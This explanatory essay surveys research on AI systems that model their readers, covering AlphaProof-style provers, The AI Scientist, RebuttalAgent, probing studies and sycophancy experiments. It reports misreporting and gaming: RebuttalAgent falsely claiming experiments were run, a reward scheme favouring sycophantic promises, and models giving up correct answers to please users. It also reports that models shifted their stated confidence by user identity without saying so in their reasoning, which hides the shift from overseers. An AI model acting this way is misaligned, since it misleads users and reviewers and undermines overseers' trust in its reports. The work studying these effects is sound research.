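Mathematicians had made similar complaints about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans", although it could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from it. Mathematicians were also angry with OpenAI about its conduct at the time, but neither man disputed that the proof was correct.

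The manuscripts may show the legibility tax on a much larger scale. OpenAI has not named the model or published its prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether training made its writing worse or whether nobody asked it to write well. Either way, a proof can pass Lean's check even if people find it unreadable.

### Letting someone else explain

A defender of science-only AI could reply that the solver doesn't have to explain anything. It can release checked results for a person or a separate system to explain. Kirchner and colleagues suggested something similar, because training a model to make its own reasoning readable may limit its performance and might even teach it to hide its intentions.

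Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this with small models. They first trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a weak verifier could check it, while keeping the same final answer. The solver got 57.0% of a set of school problems right and the translator 56.9%, while a single prover trained to be both correct and checkable got 22.3%. So the translator avoided almost all of the legibility tax, at least in answer accuracy. Kim and Lee note that the single prover didn't reason before writing its proof, which may account for part of its low score.

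The researchers ran no experiment with human readers. They measured faithfulness only by whether the translator's final answer matched the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time. The explanation could reach that answer through different reasoning from the solver's, and if the solver was wrong, a faithful translator would be wrong too.

Proof checking removes much of the second problem, although the explainer might still mislead people about what a theorem means or why it matters. People can also do the explaining. When OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, people used the model that had produced the arguments to turn them into manuscripts, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

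The Navier–Stokes proof shows that an explanation may not match the result it is supposed to explain. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who works through the paper may therefore be studying an argument that no program has checked.

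Releasing only checked results would also discard the failed attempts. Lackenby's proof began as an argument with a gap, which a proof checker would have rejected. An explainer that receives only the final proof can describe each step, but it may have to guess why the solver used that approach or what else it tried. The solver could record its search without any information about people, but somebody would have to work out which failed attempts would interest a particular mathematician.

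That takes time as well as knowledge. OpenAI says the average October result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, while Tom's Hardware reports that researchers expect checking them all could take years. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI has promised workshops and conferences on the major results, and better explanations in future releases. If human explainers can't keep up, a general language model is the obvious candidate to do the explaining, but using one brings back the model of people that the solver was designed to avoid.

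In mathematics, a reader who distrusts the explainer can go back to the checked proof. A biologist reading about a drug's predicted effect has no such check until someone runs the experiment, so it matters more to her whether the explainer knows what she finds convincing.

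## The AI Scientist and RebuttalAgent: writing papers and answering reviewers

Reviewers of scientific papers are usually in the same position as that biologist. They seldom rerun an experiment before judging it, so they have to rely on the text. An AI system that writes papers therefore has a reason to learn what reviewers accept, and a system that answers their objections has a stronger one.

### Where readers enter the AI Scientist

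The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, takes a broad topic and produces a complete machine-learning paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues describe the system in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026). Language models propose ideas and discard those too close to published work. They then write code, run experiments, develop the most promising versions further and take notes on the results.

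Readers become relevant when The AI Scientist starts writing its paper. It fills in a blank conference template section by section, which gives the paper the form reviewers expect. It also compares its draft with the literature over 20 rounds and writes a reason for including each citation.

A separate component, the Automated Reviewer, grades the finished paper. It follows the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and combines five reviews into a decision to accept or reject. The Automated Reviewer is itself a model of human reviewers, since it is designed to predict what they will approve of.

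Lu and colleagues tested it on papers submitted to another leading conference, ICLR, and measured its balanced accuracy:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{accept}\mid\text{conference accepted})+P(\text{accept not}\mid\text{conference rejected})\big]$$

For papers from 2025, which the underlying model couldn't have seen in training, the Automated Reviewer's balanced accuracy is about 66%. Human reviewers also score 66%, based on an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions, but they tend to make the opposite mistake. The Automated Reviewer accepted 83% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, but also 52% of those it had rejected. The human reviewers accepted only 48% of the papers that the other committee had accepted, and 17% of those it had rejected. The comparison is rough because the papers come from different conferences, but it suggests that the Automated Reviewer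 is much too lenient.

Lu and colleagues use the automated reviewer's scores to compare versions of the AI Scientist. Newer language models and more computing power both raised the scores. The increase may partly reflect better research and partly papers that better suit that reviewer.

In 2025 the team also submitted three papers to human reviewers at an ICLR workshop on negative results, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) notes that the organisers could in theory still have rejected it. The journal version adds that they would very likely have accepted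 it.

One success in three attempts is weak evidence, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Even if each AI-generated paper had only a 30% chance of acceptance, the probability that at least one of the three would get in is 66% (1 − 0.7³). People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, although they didn't edit them. The team's researchers judged that one paper was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

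Peer review also changed what the team wrote about its system. According to The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions*, the journal version discusses the system's weaknesses more than the preprint did and makes more modest claims about automating the whole research process. In this case, satisfying reviewers made the paper more accurate, though Sakana AI had warned against a future in which the "sole purpose" of such technology is to pass peer review.

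### Two papers that experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a harder test. They took the central research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each one to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if for the conference.

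The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The first agent had to find out whether developers can control a language model's personality by adjusting separate traits in its network. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute complained that the agent seemed to have picked its five main traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", by hand. The agent had also trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, which could make the control look more effective than it was.

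The second agent had to design an alarm that would go off when new data made a model's predictions less accurate. The model makes its predictions from tables of data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

These are faults in the science, but both reviewers also disliked the writing. Africa found it "dense and heavily hedged", and Nguyen couldn't tell which details mattered. Both papers also exceeded the page limit. Still, better writing would not have been enough. Nguyen asked for tests on more real datasets, but wrote that even these wouldn't raise his score unless the paper included a new detection method.

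AI reviewers had already raised many of these objections with the agents while the work was in progress. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing component never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One automated reviewer pointed out that a draft contained a long passage that "argues with hypothetical reviewers".

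So the agents mainly lacked the judgement to design a better experiment once an objection had shown that the old one was inadequate. Predicting the objection was easier. Kirgis and colleagues do say that the agents showed no clear "model" of what a NeurIPS-quality paper requires. That standard is partly a convention among researchers, but the whole field shares it, so an agent could learn it without knowing anything about Africa or Nguyen.

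The caveats also did some good. Nguyen gave the paper the lowest possible score, but in the same review he praised his agent's honesty and its documentation of limitations.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems.

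### How RebuttalAgent answers a reviewer

At many conferences, authors can reply to their reviews before the final decision, and a reviewer who finds the reply convincing may raise her score. *Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026) presents RebuttalAgent, a language model that drafts these replies, called rebuttals. The paper describes rebuttal as a game in which authors don't know what the reviewer knows or how she is biased, and it uses theory of mind to infer both. RebuttalAgent works for the author but explicitly models the reviewer, so it has a human model but no user model.

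It first reads the whole review and assigns the reviewer one label in each of four categories:

| Category | Possible labels |
|---|---|
| Overall stance | accept, probably accept, borderline, probably reject, reject |
| Attitude | enthusiastic, constructive, neutral, skeptical, dismissive |
| Dominant concern | novelty and significance, methodological soundness, experimental rigor, presentation and clarity |
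| Expertise | domain expert, generalist, unfamiliar |

It also classifies the comment it has to answer, for example as a major complaint about an unjustified assumption. Next, it writes a strategy, a short numbered plan for the reply. Finally, it writes the reply, using the plan and the paragraphs of the paper most similar to the comment.

One example is a paper on planning actions when a system gets a reward only for reaching its goal. The paper's method improves a plan by following the slope of a learned reward toward higher values. The reviewer objects that if the reward is zero almost everywhere, there is no slope to follow, so trying random actions should work better.

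He and colleagues print only the replies to this comment, so the first two steps here are reconstructed from their categories. The profile might describe a skeptical domain expert who worries mainly about whether the method is sound. A suitable strategy would be to concede that the reward provides little guidance, explain how the method handles this, and point to the results.

The printed reply agrees that the slope may be weak, explains that the method smooths the learned reward so small slopes remain usable, and cites a table in which the method beats both alternatives. Without the profile and strategy, the base model's reply insisted that the learned reward provides "a continuous signal" and never mentioned smoothing.

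The first reply is better because it accepts what is right in the objection and gives a specific explanation. However, the table shows only that the method works, not that smoothing is the reason. Testing that would require running the method again without smoothing.

### Rewarding a convincing answer

To train RebuttalAgent, He and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to split real reviews and the authors' replies into more than 200,000 pairs of comments and responses. They selected about 70,000 comments and had several language models write a profile, a strategy and a new reply for each. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate these examples.

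Reinforcement learning came next. The model wrote five answers to each comment, and the version from the end of the first stage scored them. The reward was

$$R = 0.1F + 0.3T + 0.3Q + 0.3D$$

$F$ checks that the output is correctly formatted. $T$ measures how well the profile and strategy match reference versions, which presumably come from the examples other language models wrote. If so, the model earns this part of the reward for matching those examples, whether or not they describe the reviewer accurately. $Q$ scores the reply's persuasiveness, clarity and use of evidence. $D$ is higher for replies that avoid stock phrases and rigid templates.

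Suppose one reply about the planning method admits that nobody has tested whether smoothing explains the results, and another confidently says that it does. If the first gets 6 for $Q$ and the second gets 9, with everything else equal, the second earns 0.9 more and training makes replies like it more likely. The scoring model might instead give the admission the higher score. But either way it can't check whether smoothing explains the results, so its score depends only on how the reply reads and what the paper says. AlphaProof could not earn a reward just by sounding convincing, because Lean checked its proofs.

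Another of the paper's examples shows that a convincing style doesn't make an answer correct. A reviewer asks whether users of an algorithm have to start again if they add variables whose values they have observed. A version of the model trained without $D$ replies that they do, while the final model replies that they don't. At least one reply is wrong, but He and colleagues compare the two only for style and prefer the final model's because it sounds less like a template.

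### Who judged the replies

On 6,000 comments, RebuttalAgent averaged 9.42 out of 10, compared with 7.96 for the base model and 9.21 for OpenAI's o3. The judge was another model that He and colleagues had trained, also starting from Qwen3-8B. Its scores agreed with human ratings more closely than GPT-4.1's did. When GPT-5 was the judge, RebuttalAgent still beat the base model, 7.83 to 6.02, but o3 scored higher than both at 8.64.

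Three people with reviewing experience rated replies to 100 comments without knowing which system had written each reply. RebuttalAgent averaged 9.57, compared with 9.26 for o3 and 8.50 for the base model. On persuasiveness alone, it scored 9.34 and the base model scored 8.12. This is good evidence that experienced reviewers like its replies. But the profiles described the reviewers who wrote the comments, not the raters, so the ratings can't show whether a reply suited the reviewer it was meant for.

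The human ratings also show a problem with training on a judge's approval. In one variant, He and colleagues used their automatic judge to supply the reward. The judge gave that model 9.45, slightly more than it gave RebuttalAgent, but the human raters gave it only 8.96, about 0.6 less than they gave RebuttalAgent. The automatic score alone would have made the change look like a small improvement.

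Removing the reviewer profile lowered the automatic score from 9.42 to 9.04, a drop equal to about a quarter of the full system's gain over the base model. Removing only the strategy lowered the score to 9.31. A third version, labelled "w/o Thinking", scored 9.37 and was on average just as persuasive as the full system. If the label means that this version had neither a profile nor a strategy, a model can learn to write equally convincing replies without first describing the reviewer.

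Another experiment also suggests that the profile contributes less than the strategy. He et al. gave RebuttalAgent's notes to a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 6.96 without them. The profile alone raised its score to 7.10, while the strategy alone, which told it what to argue, raised it to 7.80. Since RebuttalAgent wrote the strategy after the profile, the strategy may have included some information about the reviewer.

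He and colleagues report no test in which reviewers read RebuttalAgent's replies to their own comments, and no real reviewer is known to have changed a score because of it. The team used real score changes only in the training data for the automatic judge. If a reviewer had raised a score after the authors' own reply, the team treated that reply as high quality and rated it by hand. A raised score is still an imperfect guide, because a new experiment, rather than the wording, may have persuaded the reviewer.

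### Comments that need an experiment

He and colleagues left out comments that could only be answered with new experiments, such as a request to compare a method with another one, so that the model would concentrate on argument and not invent data. This was sensible, but it means RebuttalAgent never trains on cases where the right response is to run an experiment. Africa, for instance, wrote that he would raise his score if the authors answered his questions well, such as by running the experiments he suggested.

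The precaution did not fully work either. In another printed example, a reviewer asks how a paper defines a certain reference space for moving shapes and whether the choice affects performance. RebuttalAgent replies that "we have conducted additional experiments" and describes the findings, although it can't run experiments and receives only the review and parts of the paper. The reply also refers to "Section X.Y", an unfilled placeholder.

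He and colleagues present this reply as a success because it addresses what the reviewer really wants, which is experimental evidence. The reviewer does seem to have wanted that. But if the authors who send it haven't done the experiments, they would be making a false claim to the reviewer. He and colleagues tell authors to check the output critically, which would be necessary here.

Part of the scoring system may encourage such claims. The judge rates four qualities, including constructiveness, which is defined as the commitment to revisions and the specific actions taken. RebuttalAgent averages about 9.5 on constructiveness and the base model about 8.1, although neither can revise a paper. A promise to change the paper can earn a high score even when the reviewer is wrong, so the scoring rewards a form of sycophancy.

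### How much does knowing the individual help?

RebuttalAgent is built on the assumption that persuading someone requires a model of that person. Studies of persuasion outside science give this only limited support. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises large experiments, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, which found that personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive. The amount of factual information in its messages mattered more. Another study it summarises found that AI agents persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

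However, a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also covers, found that AI-written messages were significantly more persuasive when tailored to a person's psychological profile. So personalisation can help, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason AI is persuasive.

In a newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The experts included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000.

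The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that was limited to human response speed and message length. If the AI had succeeded by understanding each individual unusually well, these limits should have left much of its lead intact.

Reviewers differ from the people in these experiments, though. They know the subject and can check facts against the paper, and rebuttals are often short. For these reasons, giving more information probably does less to persuade them than it does in a political conversation. But a reviewer has written down her objections, so an author doesn't need to guess what might change her mind.

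That may explain why a profile could help RebuttalAgent when personalisation did little in other settings. Two of its labels, stance and attitude, describe how the reviewer feels about the paper, and a third describes what she knows. The dominant concern and the classification of each comment describe the objection itself, which any competent reply has to address. He et al. don't report what each label contributes, but the persuasion experiments suggest that the labels describing the objection account for most of any benefit.

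If so, a system can persuade reviewers well with a general model of people and a careful reading of the review. This weakens the case for giving it personal profiles but is not very reassuring about safety. A system that knows what reviewers tend to overlook can use that knowledge on all of them, so deleting the profiles would not make peer review an independent audit in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense.

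### Anticipating objections or fitting the judge

Good scientists imagine a sceptical reader before they publish. If the agent studying personality traits had expected Africa to object to its word counts, and so had measured the traits a second way, it would have used a model of a reviewer to improve its research. Explaining a technical term to a generalist is also part of writing honestly and clearly. He and colleagues hope RebuttalAgent will help newer researchers who don't yet know how to answer a review.

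But a system can use the same prediction to change only the wording. The reviewer then becomes more favourable although the research is no better, so her score is less useful to the conference. Rewarding a system for convincing answers gives it a reason to do this, because an experiment takes time and may give an unfavourable result. RebuttalAgent can only change the wording, since it produces only text. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could run experiments and had money left, but they also mostly changed the text. Nobody was training them to persuade, and their revisions made the papers more cautious, so this looks more like poor judgement than an attempt to win over a reviewer.

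Researchers should be able to measure how much a system fits its answers to the judge. They could give RebuttalAgent the same paper and comment twice, changing only the expertise in the reviewer's profile from "domain expert" to "unfamiliar". The amount of explanation should change, but the factual claims and the weaknesses it admits should stay the same. If an admission disappeared when the reviewer knew less, the system would be using the profile to hide a problem. RebuttalAgent's code and models are public, so others could try this.

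Conferences could also ask authors to provide the code and data for any experiment that a rebuttal mentions. This would catch many invented experiments, though it would miss explanations that sound right but haven't been tested, such as the claim that the planning method works because of smoothing.

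## Probing chat models for what they represent about the user and themselves

RebuttalAgent writes a description of the reviewer before it responds, so anyone who runs it can read that description. An ordinary chat model has no such step, but its internal activity may still contain a model of the user that nobody set out to build.

### Reading a signal and changing it

As a language model processes a conversation, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. To build a probe, researchers collect hidden states from many conversations and label each one with the fact they are looking for, such as whether the user is an expert. They then fit a simple formula to the labelled examples. For a linear probe the formula is

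$$P(\text{expert}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ contains a weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. If the probe does much better than chance on conversations it hasn't seen, the hidden state contains information about the user's expertise.

A probe can find information in a network's hidden state that the network doesn't use. If a user mentions her postdoc, the hidden state will contain some trace of the word "postdoc", and a probe can learn to detect that trace even if the model's answer doesn't depend on it.

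Researchers can test for use by changing the signal, a method called steering. They average the hidden states for experts and for novices, and add the difference to the hidden state in a new conversation:

$$h' = h+\alpha\,(\mu_{\text{expert}}-\mu_{\text{novice}})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how hard researchers push. If the answer becomes more technical while the user's words stay the same, the signal can affect answers. Any large disturbance might change what a network writes, so they also push equally hard in a random direction and compare the results.

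### A dashboard of the user

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on a version of Llama 2, a chat model from Meta. They built a dashboard that showed the readings next to the conversation and let users change them. When the researchers steered the model towards treating a user as poor, it planned cheaper trips. People who tried the dashboard liked it. It gave them some insight into the chatbot's answers, made them more aware of biased behaviour, and let them do something about it.

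The probes were 94 to 98% accurate, but they might only have been detecting words in the conversation. Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, illustrated this problem in a talk with a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce". A probe classifies this user as wealthy, but it could be detecting just the word "Rolls-Royce" rather than a fact about the user.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) checked this by training classifiers on short sequences of characters and words from the same conversations, with no access to the network. These classifiers were 92 to 98% accurate, so the probes had almost no room to do better. The conversations were role-play written to reveal the attribute, so it was easy to identify from the text alone. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model.

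The same check supports earlier reports that language models represent whether a statement is true. Garg trained a text classifier on statements comparing numbers and tested it on Spanish–English translations, where it did no better than chance (49%). The published probes reached up to 97% on the same test, so the wording of the statements can't explain their accuracy. Nobody seems to have run an equally demanding test on the dashboard's four attributes.

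The steering result is better evidence for a user model than the probe accuracies, because the trip became cheaper even though the user's words stayed the same.

### Does the model represent what a user knows?

For a research assistant, a scientist's level of understanding is more useful to know than her age. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a representation of expertise in three small models from Google and Meta. They averaged the hidden states for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". The user's expertise score is how far a hidden state lies along the resulting direction.

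They then gave the models questions from 20 professions, adding a sentence in which the user stated her profession. In nearly every profession, users whose job matched the question got higher scores than users from an unrelated field. Steering towards expertise raised the reading level of the answers, and steering away lowered it. But the formulas for reading level mostly count long sentences and difficult words, so they can't show whether an answer to an expert leaves out the steps she already knows.

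Stating the user's race or gender, which is not evidence of competence, could also change the score, while the reading level of the answers stayed much the same. A probe can therefore find information that has little visible effect on the answers, at least as measured by reading level.

Steering also has a weakness, because a signal can change a model's decisions when researchers force it up or down and still play only a small part in the decisions the model normally makes. In a second task, the models decided whether to hire applicants for an IT job. Steering Llama-3-8B away from expertise cut its hiring rate from 95% to 41%. But without steering, the applicants it rejected often had higher expertise scores than the ones it accepted, and Fuentes and Mueller found that it relied more on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork.

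### Testing the model's own opinion of the user

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study to follow up on the dashboard using newer models. It examines what a model represents about its user, regardless of whether that is accurate. The 13 attributes it covers include education, how sophisticated the user's reasoning is, and whether she prefers empirical, theoretical, intuitive or anecdotal evidence.

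The researchers show a model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user. They treat the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers as its beliefs. They then compress the model's hidden state for that conversation into 128 numbers and add them to the hidden state of a second copy of the model. The second copy is given the questions but not the conversation, so any information it has about the user must come through those numbers. Training adjusts only the compression and the way the numbers are added, until the second copy gives the same answers as the first.

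Holmov and colleagues then edited the numbers to change a represented attribute, such as the user's gender from male to female. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of answers about the attribute, compared with 21% for steering the full hidden state and 13% for a random push. The method worked on models from two other developers too, though with smaller effects. The edits also changed an average of 37% of answers about the other 12 attributes, so they were not very precise.

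Most of these tests measured what the model said about the user when asked, not how it treated her. But the edits also changed ordinary output, such as which film the model recommended, and changing the user's apparent intentions affected how often it refused requests.

A result from Holmov and colleagues casts further doubt on role-played conversations. They trained another set of probes on prompts that stated the user's attributes. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, using a measure that weights rare and common answers equally, but only about 0.4 on real conversations. Probes trained on real conversations scored about 0.7 on them. A model seems to represent a stated fact, such as "I'm a professor", differently from one it infers over a normal conversation. The expertise study also used stated facts, so its results may not apply to a scientist who never mentions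 her qualifications.

The 128 numbers in each user model were very similar from one conversation to the next, and Holmov and colleagues estimate that only about 20% of the representation was specific to the user. The rest described a default user who was male, European, middle-income and well-intentioned, though the models were confident only about the good intentions.

Chat models can quickly change how they represent the user, at least for age. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, experimenters replaced the user partway through a conversation. Without being told of the switch, the model usually updated its internal estimate of the user's age group to match the new user within one or two turns.

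### Why approval rewards knowing the user

Much of the training of chat models rewards answers that people approve of, which also rewards models for having information about those people. Suppose, for example, that a rater's beliefs are right for 80% of the questions she asks. She checks 40% of the answers carefully and approves of those only if they are correct. She approves of the other 60% if they agree with her beliefs.

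A system that always answers correctly wins her approval 88% of the time, on all the questions she is right about and 40% of the rest. A system that always agrees with her wins it 92% of the time, because she also approves its wrong answers to 60% of the questions she is wrong about. Only a system that can tell what she believes can gain the extra four points. If she checked more than half of the answers, the system that always answers correctly would do better.

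Sycophancy is what one would expect to see from this, but it doesn't prove that approval was the cause. The network that Andreas trained on an invented encyclopedia had only learned to predict text, yet it also continued articles in line with their authors' beliefs.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measures sycophancy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many academic subjects. To make sure each model knew the answers, the experimenters kept only questions it answered correctly both before and after they swapped the options. They then had the user state several wrong opinions about each question, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned its answer in response to at least one of them on 33% of questions. When the user pushed back without giving a reason, Llama abandoned its answer on 39% of questions, Mistral-7B on 11%, and Gemma-2-9B on under 1%. All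 three are chat models of similar size, so training a model to talk to people doesn't inevitably make it highly sycophantic.

Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't reliably stop it from adopting a user's false beliefs. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) took factual questions from online searches and added a false belief held by the user. When the models had at first been unsure of the answer, Qwen switched to the user's wrong answer 56% of the time with reasoning on, and Doubao 40%. Both rates were higher than with reasoning off. This is worrying for research, where an assistant will often be unsure. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), misleading suggestions from the user also lowered every model configuration's score on probability problems.

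When a model agrees with a user's wrong belief, it often still represents the right answer internally. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues in which a simple statement of opinion led models from seven families to agree with a wrong belief 64% of the time on average. The researchers traced the effect to late layers, where the user's opinion overrode what the model had learned.

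These tests require little modeling of the user, because the user states her opinion in the prompt. They show that chat models give weight to a belief the user states, but they don't show whether models also give weight to things they have inferred.

### Giving in to an educated user

The forum post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated* uses the dashboard to study sycophancy. In each test conversation, Llama 2 had solved a school arithmetic problem correctly and the user confidently insisted on a wrong answer. Across 1,000 problems, the model accepted the wrong answer 62% of the time. Using the dashboard's education signal to make the user seem educated raised that to 97%, and making the user seem uneducated lowered it to 39%. A random push of the same size made no difference.

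A commenter replied that it makes sense for an assistant to defer to people who know more than it does. The author then tested the reverse case, in which the user correctly pointed out the model's mistake. Llama accepted 86% of these corrections without steering, 99.5% when steered to represent the user as educated, and 64% when steered to represent the user as uneducated.

With an educated-seeming user, the model ends up with the right answer in 99.5% of the disagreements where she is right and 3% of those where she is wrong. Without steering, the figures are 86% and 38%. Deferring more therefore improves the final answers only if she is right in more than about 72% of disagreements. A specialist who disagrees with Llama 2 about her own field might well be right that often. On arithmetic, though, the model could have checked the answer, and it apparently didn't, since its replies were shortest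 when it deferred most often.

This result comes from one old model on one easy task, as the author acknowledges. It is still the most direct evidence here that an assistant's hidden model of the user can affect whether it tells that person the truth.

### What a model knows about itself

A research agent also needs a self-model, because it has to report what it did, how sure it is and what it can't do. RebuttalAgent claimed to have run additional experiments although it can only write text, and a better self-model might have prevented that. Some of this information can come from outside the network. A log of an agent's actions is a better record of what it did than its own account, and developers can measure how often its confident answers are right. But a log can't show how sure the agent is about a new result.

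It is hard to test whether a language model knows anything about its own internal state, because it has read a great deal of human writing about inner states and can imitate it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic therefore created a state they could check. They found the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's hidden state. They told the model that they might do this and asked whether it noticed anything. On control trials, they added nothing.

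Claude Opus 4.1 could sometimes detect that something had been added and then name the concept, as could some other models at lower rates. Claude Opus 4.1 reported a change before it had mentioned the concept, so the report must have depended on something inside the network. Had the report come later, the model could have discovered the concept by reading its own output, because an added concept tends to make a model write about it.

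*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the same kind of test and tells the model that half of the trials are controls. Without the controls, a model that always answered yes would appear to detect every added concept. Suppose a model answers yes on 30% of the trials with an added concept and on 2% of the controls. It misses most of the added concepts, but the 28-point difference is evidence that it detects some of them. Naming the right concept is stronger evidence, because the model could have named thousands of others.

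The ability is unreliable and rather narrow. Noticing an artificial disturbance after a warning is different from noticing that one has only half understood a proof. The models also report details they may have no access to. When Claude called an added concept "overly intense", the researchers thought this might be an embellishment suggested by the prompt. A scientist reading an agent's account of its own doubts couldn't tell the accurate parts from such embellishments.

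### Self-reports that depend on who is asking

A model's statements about itself can also depend on its model of the user. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 very hard exam questions and asked it to estimate its chance of solving each one. They varied only the user's identity, which they conveyed through an email address and a short memory file. The 280 identities included well-known AI researchers, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary members of the public.

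A question's difficulty doesn't depend on who asks about it, but Claude's estimates were 1.5 percentage points lower on average when a well-known AI researcher was asking than when an ordinary user was. Claude was also 1.4 points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would do in an ethical dilemma. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, its confidence about the dilemmas was 5 points lower than with ordinary users. In a repeat of the dilemmas on 24 models from several companies, 22 were less confident with her than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

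These effects are small, and 1.5 points wouldn't mislead anyone about a result. The experiment also measured how the estimates moved, not their accuracy, so Claude may have been better calibrated with the researchers than with everyone else. It is more troubling that the models mentioned the user in their reasoning in under 1% of trials in the main experiment, although only a summary of Claude Sonnet's reasoning was available. An overseer who reads an agent's reasoning would be unlikely to notice that the agent had adjusted its stated confidence for the user.

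### The missing test on a science-only model

All the chat models in these studies learned from general human writing, and most were trained further on human approval. The experiments therefore show that such models represent their users to some extent, but they don't show why. The models might have needed to represent users in order to assist them, or they might have picked this up from the text. Holmov and colleagues found that their three models represent users in partly compatible ways, which fits both explanations because the models do similar jobs and learned from similar text.

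Separating the explanations would take a model that learned only from science. Garg did probe one, scGPT, which biologists use to study gene activity in single cells. The probe looked for how much a gene's activity varies between cells for biological reasons, as opposed to measurement noise. To interpret the score $R$, Garg compared it with a floor, which is what simple features of the input can already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input can predict:

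$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{R-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

scGPT scored 0.81 on one dataset, where the floor was 0.60, and 0.57 on another, where the floor was 0.13. Despite the different scores, it recovered similar shares of the available gain over the floor, 57% and 52%. Across four datasets the share ranged from 28% to 57%. The method clearly works on a scientific model, but Garg looked for information about genes, and no published experiment seems to probe a science-only model for information about people.

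A theorem prover would be a good subject for a probing experiment. Researchers could train a small network only on formal statements and proofs, without the publicly available code and mathematical text that AlphaProof started from. They would give it a theorem and the first few steps of a proof written by a person. Beginners and experts often start proofs differently, so the researchers could test whether a probe can predict the writer's experience from the network's hidden state. The baseline would be a classifier that uses only surface features of the steps, such as their length and which commands they use.

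The researchers would next make two copies of the network and continue training both on the same problems. One would be rewarded only for proofs that Lean accepts, while the other would also need human readers to rate its proofs as clear. If only the second copy came to represent readers beyond the floor, training for approval would be enough to create a human model, and proving theorems would not require one. If both did, that would suggest that the problems themselves contain information about people, as Kumar and Garrabrant suspected, or that completing another person's proof requires such information. Steering could then test whether the network uses what it represents about readers. If it does, pushing it towards "expert" should make its proofs skip more steps, while a random push should not.

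If the probe found nothing in either copy, it might have missed something that was there. Researchers could check for this by training a third copy with each writer's experience included in the input and a reward for adapting to it. If the probe found nothing in that copy either, its results on the first two would be very weak evidence that nothing was there.

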